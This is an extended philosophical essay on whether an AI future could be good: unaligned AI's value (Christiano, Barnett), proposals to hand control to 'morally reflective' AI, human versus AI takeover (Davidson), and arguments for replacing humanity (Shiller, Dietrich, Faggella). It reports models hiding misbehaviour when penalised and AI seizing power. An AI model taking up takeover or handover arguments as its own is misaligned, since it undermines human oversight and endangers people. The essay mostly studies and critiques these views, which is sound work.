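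The extra value can be large without justifying misery if it depends on a condition. In the example of the 1,000 lives, humanity's survival might be worth 100, but only if total welfare is at least zero. Humans with a total welfare of 50 would then score 150 and beat happier robots who scored 120 and had no extra value. A human future with a welfare of −2 would get no extra value and would be worse than extinction. The drawback is that the score drops suddenly. A human future with a total welfare of zero is worth 100, but making one life slightly worse brings it down to −2. Extra value that grew gradually as lives improved would avoid the drop, though somebody would have to choose how fast it grew.

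Whether World 2 meets the condition depends on how the condition is worded. Moral agents with no feelings and no welfare of any kind have a total welfare of zero. If the condition is only that welfare must not be negative, they meet it, and their survival could have the full extra value. They would probably fail a condition that required them to flourish or have lives worth living.

### Paperclips, tyrants and a lone survivor

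Someone who wants agency to survive could think it is good in itself, good only when agents use it well, or important only because other goods depend on it. These views differ on some extreme cases.

| View of agency | A paperclip maker instead of an empty world | A cruel but rational civilization instead of an empty world | A billion moral agents instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in itself | Better, if any goal-seeking counts | Better in one way | Better, unless one is enough |
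| Good only when used well | No better | Worse | Better if they treat one another well |
| A condition of other goods | No better if nobody benefits | Depends on what else it contains | Better if some goods need company |

Even if the paperclip maker feels nothing, it is an extraordinary agent by the thin definition, because it finds iron, designs furnaces and overcomes every obstacle. If pursuing goals were good in itself, we would have reason to be glad that it took over a world that would otherwise have stayed lifeless. We would also have reason to leave a few million chess programs playing one another on a solar-powered satellite as a backup. I doubt that anyone would sacrifice much for either.

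Philosophers in the tradition of Kant can explain why bare goal-seeking isn't what we should hope survives. Kant said that we must treat humanity as an end in itself, and by "humanity" he meant more than skill at satisfying desires. Theunissen instead holds that people matter because they can be good for themselves. They have ends that give point to what they do, so they can lead lives that are good for them. The paperclip maker has an end too, but if nothing can go well or badly for it, that end doesn't give it a good life.

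The cruel civilization is harder to dismiss, because its members are moral agents. They have excellent scientists and understand that torture is wrong, but they keep a large population of slaves. Whether they have the special value of rational beings depends on what Kant meant by the end in itself, which scholars dispute. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, defends the view that the end in itself is a good will, meaning the will of a rational being committed to morality. The tyrants would then lack that value. Glasgow thinks the end in itself is some more minimal capacity for reason, which they have as fully as anyone.

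Glasgow's reading fits how we think we should treat people who already exist. For example, even a murderer has a right to a fair trial. But we can respect a murderer without wanting more murderers to exist, and it would be strange to create a planet of tyrants because each would have that right. When we ask which agents should exist after us, Dean's emphasis on how agents use their reason seems closer to what matters.

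The tyrants' ability to understand morality could still make their world better than one run by equally cruel machines that can't, because the tyrants might change. If they had an independent 1% chance of abolishing slavery in each century, they would have about a 63% chance of doing so within ten thousand years. This possibility is a reason to value their moral agency, but only for what they might eventually do with it. That reason disappears if their institutions are locked in, and even a good chance of reform might not make up for ten thousand years of slavery. Their science would have some value on Knutzen's view, but hardly enough to justify the slaves' suffering.

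If a duty like Jonas's requires only that some responsible being exists, one machine that can answer for its actions would satisfy it as well as a billion would. If instead each agent's rational activity adds the same amount of value, a billion agents are a billion times better than one. We would then have reason to fill the planet with rational agents. Similar conclusions have put people off judging outcomes by total happiness.

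Neither answer explains why a lone survivor seems so much worse off than two. One agent could complete a proof or protect a forest, but it couldn't keep a promise to a friend, apologise to one, or hear from anyone that it had made a mistake. Much of what is good about moral agency requires at least one other agent, and some activities, such as playing a symphony, require many. This suggests that the number of agents matters because of what they can do together, as well as because each one matters once it exists.

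Suppose a billion agents are unfeeling copies of one program that always receive the same inputs and make the same choices. Shutting down all but one would end no friendship and interrupt no project, and it's not obvious that they were ever a billion agents. If the copies had instead lived apart for a century, made different promises and come to depend on one another, losing all but one would be a disaster, even though a responsible being would still exist.

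## How good a future run by unaligned AI would be

If AI outlasts humanity, it may be AI that people tried and failed to control. Unaligned AI is AI that is not trying to do what its builders want. Its goal could instead be to fill the galaxy with paperclips, or with happy and interesting minds.

Much of the debate about how good such a future would be goes back to a 2018 argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do, so an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them is aligned, even if the owner prefers oranges. An AI that ignored its owner would be unaligned but could still do a great deal of good.

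Unaligned AI could come to run the world with or without killing everyone. People might survive but gradually lose power, as David Duvenaud discussed in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Duvenaud compared humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. People who live under AI can suffer, and might also regain control. After extinction neither is possible, and all that matters is what the machines do with the universe. Christiano concentrated on what AI would do with other stars and galaxies and set aside what would happen to people on Earth, so his estimates leave out the harm of killing eight billion people, which would be terrible however well the AI used the galaxies.

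### Children and corporations

Christiano thinks people confuse two properties that an AI might have. It might be a moral patient, so that mistreating it would be wrong, and it might want things that would be good to bring about. Someone could oppose cruelty to conscious AI and still refuse to let it control the galaxy. Christiano thinks what an AI wants matters much more for the long-run future than what it feels.

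Many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They agree that it would be bad to leave the future to a paperclip maker, but they don't believe a real AI would want something so dull. Christiano suspects that they are thinking of AI as a child, as Moravec did, and says it would be just as accurate to compare it to a corporation. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit. That might have some value, but it isn't obvious that it would. He doesn't think either comparison is accurate, and uses the corporation mainly to make the comparison to a child less persuasive.

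He also worries that sympathy will mislead people, because companies will be able to train AI to seem lovable. An AI with a corporation's aims could be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted that it should inherit the universe would look like a monster. People could also make the opposite mistake and feel too little sympathy, as they have with many animals.

### What the 25% guess implies

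Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. If another civilization might evolve after us, extinction is worth more than 0. Using the earlier estimate of 0.27, the minimum rises to about 0.93.

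His guess for unaligned AI in general is far lower. He estimated that AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align it, and said more thought could move the figure to 0% or to more than 90%. An average of 25% could mean that every unaligned AI is worth a quarter as much as an aligned one, or that one in four is just as good and the rest are worthless. In the second case, it would be extremely useful to know how to tell them apart.

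Suppose there is a 70% chance of aligned AI, a 20% chance of unaligned AI and a 10% chance that nothing replaces us. If a future run by aligned AI is worth 1, one run by unaligned AI is worth v, and one in which nothing replaces us is worth 0, the expected value is 0.7 + 0.2v. The table also shows how much we would gain by shifting one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another.

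| Value of unaligned AI (v) | Expected value | Gain from shifting 1 point from unaligned to aligned AI | Gain from shifting 1 point from nothing to unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 |

If a future run by unaligned AI is worth 0.25 times as much as one run by aligned AI, as Christiano guesses, alignment work keeps three quarters of the value it would have if the unaligned future were worthless. His guess should therefore change few people's priorities. At 0.9, alignment work keeps only a tenth of that value, and someone who cared only about the long-run future should worry much more about disasters that would leave neither humans nor AI, such as a plague that kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves.

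Some people would assign a high v even to the paperclip maker. One reader of Christiano's argument said that human civilization would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe, and that our biological descendants in a million years won't share our values either. Few people seem to agree. Christiano answered that even if the value of paperclips were halfway between that of extinction and flourishing, avoiding them would still be nearly as important.

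### The golden rule and the simulated civilization

Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his first argument is the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would want them to help him if their positions were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and would be uneasy if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri. If AI is very hard to align, we may be like a civilization that happened to reach the universe's resources before some aliens did. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to give way to the aliens rather than cling to control and run a serious risk of extinction. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as we do, but he accepts that it almost certainly wouldn't.

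Any people living on Alpha Centauri would have a complaint if we cheated them, but on a view like Finneron-Burns's, an AI that nobody builds has no complaint. The golden rule is therefore a better guide to how we should treat an existing unaligned AI than to whether we should create one.

Christiano's second argument involves a way of building AI that he describes as implausible and "completely insane". Engineers simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilization. Shortly before that civilization reaches our level of technology, they show its people the real world and give them control of it. These people would know less than we do, but because they would live in computers, they might think a thousand times faster, and ecological collapse couldn't starve them. They would also be more able to align their own AI, because it wouldn't think much faster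 than they did.

If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and get a different one. Christiano thinks this shuffle would leave everyone better off than if each civilization took a 10% chance of extinction. But a ruthless civilization could keep its own world and take someone else's too. The engineers would therefore test each simulated civilization and release it only if it would do the same for others rather than risk extinction. They would also have to check that it was selective about whom it released, since a civilization that released anyone could pass control to a ruthless one.

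Christiano thinks the test could take fewer resources than one might expect, because the engineers could predict how a civilization would behave by simulating small groups of its people making important decisions. He adds that even a selfish person has some reason to take part, because we can't be sure that we are the ones running the test. If we are inside someone else's simulation, kindness to the people we simulate might be what gets us out.

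Readers pointed out several difficulties. The simulated people might guess that they were in a simulation and only pretend to be nice. The engineers would need a deep understanding of alien societies to predict how aliens would behave in situations that couldn't be fully simulated, and gaining that understanding might be as hard as alignment. The project could also be monstrous, because rerunning evolution until it produced a civilization would create vast numbers of animals and people who could suffer, many of them in attempts that the engineers then abandoned.

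Another reader asked whether this AI would really be unaligned, since we would choose it for having values we approve of. By Christiano's definition it would be unaligned, because its people would pursue their own projects and not ours. The example shows that a successor might deserve control without being obedient. The example is much weaker evidence about the AI that companies build, which learns from human text and from rewards for completing tasks, and has never had to live in a society.

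### Barnett's case that alignment may not matter to utilitarians

Christiano still strongly preferred aligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett doubts that total utilitarians have much reason to share this preference. They count every being's happiness or satisfied preferences equally, and a future run by unaligned AI would satisfy some beings' preferences too. Alignment matters to them only if it makes good conscious lives more common. It might if aligned AI were more likely than unaligned AI to be conscious or to want to create other conscious beings.

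Barnett sees little reason to expect aligned AI to be more conscious than unaligned AI. Many people think that octopuses are conscious, although their intelligence evolved separately from ours. If their consciousness also evolved separately, consciousness probably isn't a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and computers could process information in the same way. Even AI with absurd goals could be conscious. A civilization of paperclip makers might take real satisfaction in each new paperclip, as a person can in a luxury watch. That would put the civilization in World 3 rather than World 2.

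Barnett is also unconvinced that aligned AI would create more conscious beings. Hardly any humans are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as farmers breed animals for meat. Many people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. Barnett expects that people with aligned AI would mainly spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs did the work more cheaply, and the same would be true under unaligned AI. Unaligned AI would also learn human moral concepts from its training data, and might adopt utilitarian ones more readily than humans have.

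Barnett concludes that the value of alignment is very uncertain for a total utilitarian, and plausibly close to zero. When a critic pressed him, he gave a more than 30% chance that alignment work does harm by total utilitarian standards. But he thinks alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares about preserving the human species or about the people alive today.

### Good lives on purpose or by accident

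A critic in the same thread disagreed with Barnett about where value would come from. The critic expects nearly all of it to come from agents who deliberately set out to create good lives, and very little from the side effects of economic activity. Even if only 10% of people cared about this, the critic argued, they might be able to buy most of the computing power cheaply, because the other 90% would be bidding for land on Earth and other status symbols.

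Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer produces 1 unit of welfare when it runs part of the economy and 100 units when it runs minds designed to have wonderful lives. A human future that devotes 10 of every 100 computers to wonderful lives would produce 10 × 100 + 90 × 1, or 1,090 units. An unaligned AI that devoted none to them would produce 100, even if all its workers were conscious. If it devoted 10 to its own idea of a wonderful life, the result would depend on whether that idea was a good one. The critic thought two agents trying to maximise good experiences could easily disagree so much that one would achieve only a hundredth as much as the other, judged by the other's standards. In that case, each of the AI's 10 computers would produce 1 unit by human standards, and the total would still be 100.

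Barnett replied that happiness counts equally whether the motive is selfish or altruistic, so an AI that gave itself extremely intense pleasure would also be creating value. The critic answered that selfish agents have little reason to create many others. For example, the world's roughly ten billion humans could enjoy themselves enormously while using only a tiny part of what a galaxy's computers could support.

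Another critic offered a simple model in which human moral concepts allow for a million different sets of values, and living humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. Aligned AI gives each of those 1,000 equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. Unaligned AI picks S of the million sets at random. The chance that it picks yours is S/1,000,000, and if it does, yours gets a weight of 1/S. The expected weight of your values is therefore 1/1,000,000 whatever S is, which makes aligned AI a thousand times better for you.

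The factor of a thousand comes from assuming that unaligned AI picks its values at random. Barnett rejects this assumption because AI learns from human data. If there were a 10% chance that it picked up the same 1,000 sets of values as humans, the expected weight of your values would rise to about 1/10,000. That is a hundred times better than picking at random but only a tenth as good as alignment. To conclude that unaligned AI would be nearly as good as aligned AI, Barnett would need to be confident that it would learn to share human values, not just understand them.

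Barnett also asked whether the same reasoning should make us afraid of our own descendants, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago. The second critic would be alarmed by descendants who thought they had a duty to enslave their enemies, but expects to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AI. People probably become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. The usual method of training AI uses reward to change the network without giving it the reward as an input, so the AI may have nothing that works as pleasure and pain do in animals.

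In an online debate, one participant guessed that AI that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of human control. The same person guessed 50% to 90% for aliens, partly because they would have evolved in a situation somewhat like ours. The opponent found it bizarre to trust aliens more than machines trained on human data, but gave a similar figure for AI, valuing unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15% of aligned AI built tomorrow. On the same scale, the opponent valued aligned AI built a century later at 50%, mainly because they cared about the people and communities that exist now, and much of that would be gone.

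The first critic in Barnett's thread guessed that other humans would achieve between 5% and 20% of what was possible by the critic's own standards, and that unaligned AI would achieve between 1% and 5%. That makes AI control worth about 20% to 25% as much as human control. All these guesses are close to Christiano's 25%, but they come from people who read one another's arguments, and nobody calculated them from evidence. They mainly show that even people who worry about AI takeover often don't think it would make the future worthless.

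### Handing over to AI that reflects

Some people would deliberately give AI control while humans are still alive. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, as long as it thinks carefully about ethics and changes its values when it finds good reasons to. The essay appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

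Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could be more virtuous than people because engineers can aim for virtue, which was never a goal of evolution. It could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that would overwhelm human governments. Using AI only as an adviser wouldn't be enough, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. If a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals was extremely important, most would probably carry on as before. The essay compares a human veto over AI decisions to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

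The argument depends on how much better a well-run future could be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of one based on the right values, and that a future not guided by any moral theory, which is what to expect if humans stay in charge, would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Human control would then achieve less than 1% of the value of the best future. On these figures, handing control to AI with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of a worthless one would be more than five times better than human control. But nobody can check the figures, and human control could easily turn out better if some of the AI-run futures were much worse than worthless.

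The essay sets six conditions for a handover to AI. People should have strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly scheming, perhaps from how it behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. It should be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help judge. It should not want to lock in its present values. Its preferences should be stable enough to change only for good reasons, which isn't yet true of AI. It should be vastly more intelligent than humans. Finally, it should have succeeded at less important jobs, such as running a company.

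In this future, humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AI decided what to do with distant galaxies. The handover could happen gradually if countries gave digital minds the vote, since these minds might become numerous enough to decide nearly everything. Bentham's Bulldog admits that humans would lose political power, but replies that denying digital minds the vote would disenfranchise far more beings. This would be very different from an AI seizing power or carrying on after everyone had died, because people would have tested and chosen the AI.

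Readers replying to the essay in Forethought's newsletter objected that states or companies could capture the AI. States and companies can rewrite an AI's whole mind, which nobody can yet do to a person. A company could build a virtuous AI, wait until society gave the AI power, and then alter it or make millions of copies that voted the company's way. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AI under a corporation's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. That doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could meet all six conditions at the handover and lose its virtue soon after. The essay also suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree before anything happens, which would help, though one reader thought a small conspiracy could manipulate all of them.

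It would also be hard to know whether the AI had good moral judgment. Philosophers who disagree about population ethics can't design a test that shows whether an AI has found the right answer. They could check its reasoning for mistakes, but two careful reasoners can start from different intuitions and never agree. Another reader doubted that there are any moral truths to find. The essay's alternative is for AI to work out a compromise among human values, but the same reader thought nobody has good enough data on what ten billion people value.

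One objector wouldn't trust the moral judgment of an AI that has no body and can't fear extinction, because it would have no feeling for what is at stake. Personal experience can't be strictly necessary for good judgment, since a judge without children can decide a custody case well, although that judge has at least had the related experience of being a child.

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover of power to AI to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. After human extinction, no humans would be left to call one. Even if humans survived, they couldn't force a far more intelligent AI to obey the convention, so they would have to rely on the AI's good character, which they would doubt if they wanted power back.

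### A human tyrant or an AI

AI that does what people want can be dangerous too, because it might do what one ruthless person wants. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares a world seized by AI with one seized by a person or small group using AI. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

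Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it more closely than a society can watch its members. This is somewhat optimistic, since some models have learned to hide their misbehaviour when developers penalised it. Davidson should also compare the AIs and people who would seize power, rather than the averages. The AI's training would have gone wrong in some way, and the person would probably be unusually ruthless.

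This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the average person scores 0 for moral goodness and the average AI scores 1. Both groups follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for humans and 2 for AI, because we know less about what AI will value. If only those who score below −1 would seize power, the average AI that did so would score −2.05 and the average human −1.19. The AI would be worse, although AI is better on average. If the human standard deviation were also 2, the average human who seized power would score −2.28 and be worse than the AI.

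Davidson warns that a single cut-off is too simple. Whether an agent takes over depends more on its respect for laws and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals, so an AI might want good things for everyone and still take over to bring them about. He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful and to make disastrous mistakes. But a human ruler who already had everything might have less reason to be cruel, and future AI may get most of its training from automatically scored tasks, such as writing software, which reward it for finishing the job and not for being kind.

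In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a critic pointed out that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as identifying measuring rulers instead of tumours. The critic also thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, because most of what people want beyond physical needs, such as being loved or feared, involves other people. A tyrant would therefore need subjects, and as long as there were people, their lives might one day improve. Another commenter replied that a ruler like Hitler might kill more than 95% of humanity if he could replace anyone he chose with machines, and that AI could also give him companions who were funnier, braver and more attractive than any human.

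People have less reason than they used to for hoping to outlast a tyrant, because an AI-run state could enforce his values for millions of years. His subjects would still exist, though, whereas an AI that took over might leave no one alive. People who value humanity itself therefore have more reason to fear the AI, but someone who mainly wants to prevent misery might reasonably fear the tyrant more.

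### Suffering that nobody intended

Christiano's range for the value of unaligned AI is 0% to over 90%, but the value could also be negative, because an AI that wasn't cruel could still cause enormous suffering if it didn't care.

Pain is widespread among animals, probably because it is a simple way of guiding behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of robots or smaller programs to work for it might make them able to feel pain too, if that made them more effective. Humans evolved to feel empathy partly because they depended on one another, but an AI with no rivals or partners might have no use for it. The workers could then suffer on a huge scale, and the AI's goals would give it no reason to prevent this.

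How likely an indifferent AI is to create suffering depends partly on what suffering requires. It would probably create many programs that suffer if very simple ones can, but might create few or none if suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself. Very intelligent workers also might not need pain, since people working hard toward a goal mostly avoid it. One of Barnett's readers thought fear and stress were more likely to be useful to such minds.

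Even a small chance of this could make the average value of a future run by unaligned AI negative. Suppose 95% of unaligned AIs would create a future worth 0.3, and 5% would create one worth −10. The average is 0.285 − 0.5, or about −0.22, so an empty universe would be better, on average, than one run by unaligned AI. In the earlier example, which had a 20% chance of unaligned AI, the expected value would fall from 0.75 under Christiano's guess to about 0.66.

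Alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent this suffering. An AI built to care only about humans could be just as indifferent to its own workers. Human survival might not help either. One reader of Christiano's argument proposed an AI devoted to preserving the species but sharing no other human values. Another reader thought this would be much worse than extinction by nuclear war. The first reader imagined people kept unconscious in containers across the universe, which would at least be painless, but such an AI's goal wouldn't rule out something worse.

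### Keeping the decision open

Christiano prefers aligned AI mainly because it lets people decide later. If they keep control and become convinced that some other kind of AI should inherit the universe, they can hand it over then, whereas a mistaken handover now might be irreversible. He therefore treats a good but unaligned successor as a plan B in case alignment proves too difficult.

Waiting to decide whether to hand control to an AI can be better even for someone who thinks AI would do better than humans on average. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 100, and a future run by a particular AI is equally likely to be worth 150 or 70. Handing over control now is worth 110 on average, which is better than never handing it over. But if people can first find out what the AI's future would be worth, and hand over control only if it is worth 150, the average rises to 125.

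That advantage depends on people acting on what they learn. Waiting is better only if they would hand over to the good AI more than 40% of the time. If they would do so only 20% of the time, waiting would be worth 105, which is less than handing over now. Barnett rejects the argument for a similar reason. He thinks it assumes that the human species' values are special, when most people aren't utilitarians and each generation will be replaced by another with different values anyway. Bentham's Bulldog adds that leaving power with humans is also risky, because humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

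Waiting would also hurt people alive now, many of whom would die before they could benefit from AI. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which, on one common assumption about how much people value extra wealth, it could be worth accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for what AI might provide. If extra wealth quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer, the acceptable risk is much lower, unless AI also greatly extends people's lives. This could be a reason for people alive now to hurry, but it doesn't affect whether unaligned AI would use the galaxies well.

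The case for waiting is stronger when the alternative is extinction than when it is AI rule over living people. People under AI rule might persuade the AI to step aside, or at least tell it what they think it is getting wrong. After extinction, only the AI could correct its mistakes. An AI still willing to question its values would keep some options open, while one that wanted only paperclips would close nearly all of them.

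A reader of Barnett's argument suggested that the options worth preserving needn't be specifically human. On this view, people should avoid anything that stops a better kind of mind from ever developing, including an AI too weak to be a worthy successor but strong enough to kill everyone.

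## The argument for replacing humanity with better beings

Paul Christiano would hand the world to a good unaligned AI only as a fallback, in case aligning AI proves too hard. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that even if nothing threatened humanity and people could build whatever minds they liked, the "good and decent thing" would be for humans to die out and leave the planet to artificial beings with better lives.

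### Shiller's premises and limits

The argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build these minds without human failings, such as cruelty, prejudice and bodies that decay with age.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
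4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support better lives if artificial beings had them.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them.

He says nobody should force this change on people who don't want it, and nobody should have to kill themselves. Couples could raise artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He doesn't call for stopping people from having natural children, and he leaves open whether humanity would be wrong to refuse to die out. He also thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring.

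These limits make the proposal humane but slow, and voluntary extinction would fail unless almost everyone agreed to it and their descendants kept agreeing. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years, to shrink to one person. If 1% of people instead had three children per couple, and their descendants all did the same, the population would be back above eight billion within twelve generations.

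One of the three objections Shiller answers is that imperfection gives human lives depth, because an achievement means more when the person could have failed. He grants that a life without obstacles might be meaningless, but thinks it very unlikely that humans have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate solvency later. If some imperfections are good for a mind, its designers could include them, even a gambling problem or a tendency to be unlucky in love.

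Shiller thinks it would probably be simpler to start from scratch than to perfect humans with medicine and genetics, because our bodies aren't easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food and a good deal of space. Finally, someone might want to keep humans because they add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and that humans have destroyed much of the world's natural variety. It may also be unfair to create someone with a worse life just to make the world more varied. If preserving a species is good, he thinks a few small communities would be enough, and he would allow those.

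### Minds without our faults

Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious and argues for this only briefly. Neurons seem to control everything we do, so if engineers could replicate what neurons do, they could build creatures that act just as we do. We would then be under considerable pressure to think that they also feel as we do. He accepts that a sceptic could reasonably say we will never know. But the sceptic's position is awkward, because a better understanding of minds might one day remove the doubt and leave the moral argument standing.

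Shiller reasons that evolution selected for survival and not for well-being, so an engineer has no need to copy human failings. Eric Dietrich, also a philosopher, had made a similar case ten years earlier in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), with more emphasis on the harm that humans do. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species and that evolution has built violence and discrimination into our psychology, so education can't remove them. He proposes that we build a race of machines, "Homo sapiens 2.0", with only what is good about us, and then "exit, stage left".

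Dietrich considers the objection that machines with a purely scientific outlook would never feel awe, and so would make no art or profound science. They would inherit our knowledge that fusion powers the Sun without ever having thought the Sun was a god. He replies that the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists at all, would still astonish them.

His case against humans is less convincing. Murder rates differ more than tenfold between countries whose people share the same evolutionary history, so institutions and upbringing must be able to change behaviour a great deal. The machines may also be harder to perfect than either philosopher supposed. Both imagined engineers choosing a mind's traits, but today's language models learn from human writing, including its prejudices, and some have learned to hide misbehaviour from the people who penalise it. Even well-made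 machines might become selfish if they had to compete, as Dan Hendrycks argues. These points don't refute Shiller, whose conclusion applies only once people can build such beings, but they do suggest that people are nowhere near being able to.

### From not harming future people to creating happier ones

Suppose one generation burns so much coal that people two centuries later live with floods and failed harvests. Burning the coal also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so those later people would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the coal didn't make them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think burning the coal would be wrong, and Shiller bases his third premise on that judgment.

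Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, it is hard to explain why we would have no reason to make it much better for a small sacrifice. When a choice determines who will exist, no particular person goes from better off to worse off, so the idea that harming people is worse than failing to help them doesn't seem to explain the difference. We can only compare the well-being of different possible populations, and a rule against choosing the lower level looks the same as a rule in favour of choosing the higher. Shiller adds that nearly every far-reaching policy will have some bad effects in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if good effects couldn't make up for them.

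Someone can condemn burning the coal without accepting all of this. On one view, we owe later people a decent life, whoever they turn out to be. Suppose a decent life scores 50 on some scale. Burning the coal is wrong if it means that people live at 30 when others could have lived at 70. But if humans would live at 70 and artificial beings at 95, both are above 50, and nobody has to replace the humans. Good effects can still offset bad ones where they lift people up to 50. However, this view would let us choose a future at 51 over one at 95 for a trivial gain, which also seems wrong. Most people would probably say that there is some reason to raise well-being above the minimum, but a weaker one than the reason to reach it. This keeps part of Shiller's principle, though perhaps not enough to justify ending a species.

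Shiller also appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect will have the best life. Shiller thinks this applies to artificial progeny too, since being made of silicon is morally irrelevant. But Savulescu's principle compares a couple's own possible children. If a clinic offered a couple a stranger's embryo that would probably have a somewhat happier life than any child of theirs, few people would think the couple had to accept it. If the couple may prefer their own child, then perhaps humans may prefer human descendants. Shiller could answer that the gain from creating artificial progeny is enormous, which would make this preference harder to defend.

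The easiest part of the premise to challenge is probably the condition that we sacrifice little. Even if artificial successors preserved some of the confidence that Samuel Scheffler thinks we get from having people after us, many people also want grandchildren and would consider giving them up a large sacrifice. Shiller calls our attachment to the species understandable but doubts that anyone can find a weighty justification for it. But losing the species would be a sacrifice even without one, just as a man who loves the sea loses something when he moves inland, even if he can't show that the coast is better.

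### Whether humans would have to die out

Finite resources give people a reason to share with artificial beings, but hardly any reason to die out for them. Suppose the Earth could support either 100 humans with a well-being of 60 each or 1,000 artificial beings with a well-being of 90 each. If the artificial beings get everything, total well-being is 90,000. If one human stays, there is room for 990 artificial beings and the total is 89,160, about 1% lower.

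Machines also don't have to live on Earth. The planet receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and beings that don't need air could collect much of the rest in space. Humans could then keep the whole planet with almost no loss to anyone. Someone who wanted the greatest possible total value would still want to use the Earth for better lives, but that is a much less attractive demand than sharing most of the available resources.

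If followed strictly, the argument also applies to animals and to the artificial beings themselves. In a footnote, Shiller mentions a stronger thesis, which he considers about as plausible, that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give the resources to artificial beings. This would end the immense suffering of wild animals. Once the artificial beings could design something happier than themselves, they would have the same reason to die out in its favour.

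Shiller acknowledges that readers could take these conclusions as a sign that one of his assumptions is wrong. He says a sceptic could deny that people can create artificial minds or know that they have done so, argue that humans have something valuable that nothing could replace, or hold that we owe very little to future generations.

### People who welcome AI succession

Shiller wrote for other philosophers, but similar views now have followers in the technology industry. The best-known organiser among them is Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company. A 2025 WIRED article, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes a symposium he held in a $30 million mansion. Its subject was the "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Faggella wants the successor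 to be conscious and able to keep developing and creating new kinds of experience, an ability he calls autopoiesis.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another symposium that Faggella held, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame further if it can. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that people should merge with AI, though only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a large AI company said that no humans needed to survive, because AI had learned from human text and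 so the human spirit would live on.

The researcher's reason is weak, since a library would preserve the text too. Faggella's torch metaphor also supports less than he wants, because a torch can light another without going out. Wanting to spread consciousness is therefore no reason for humans to disappear unless they hinder its spread.

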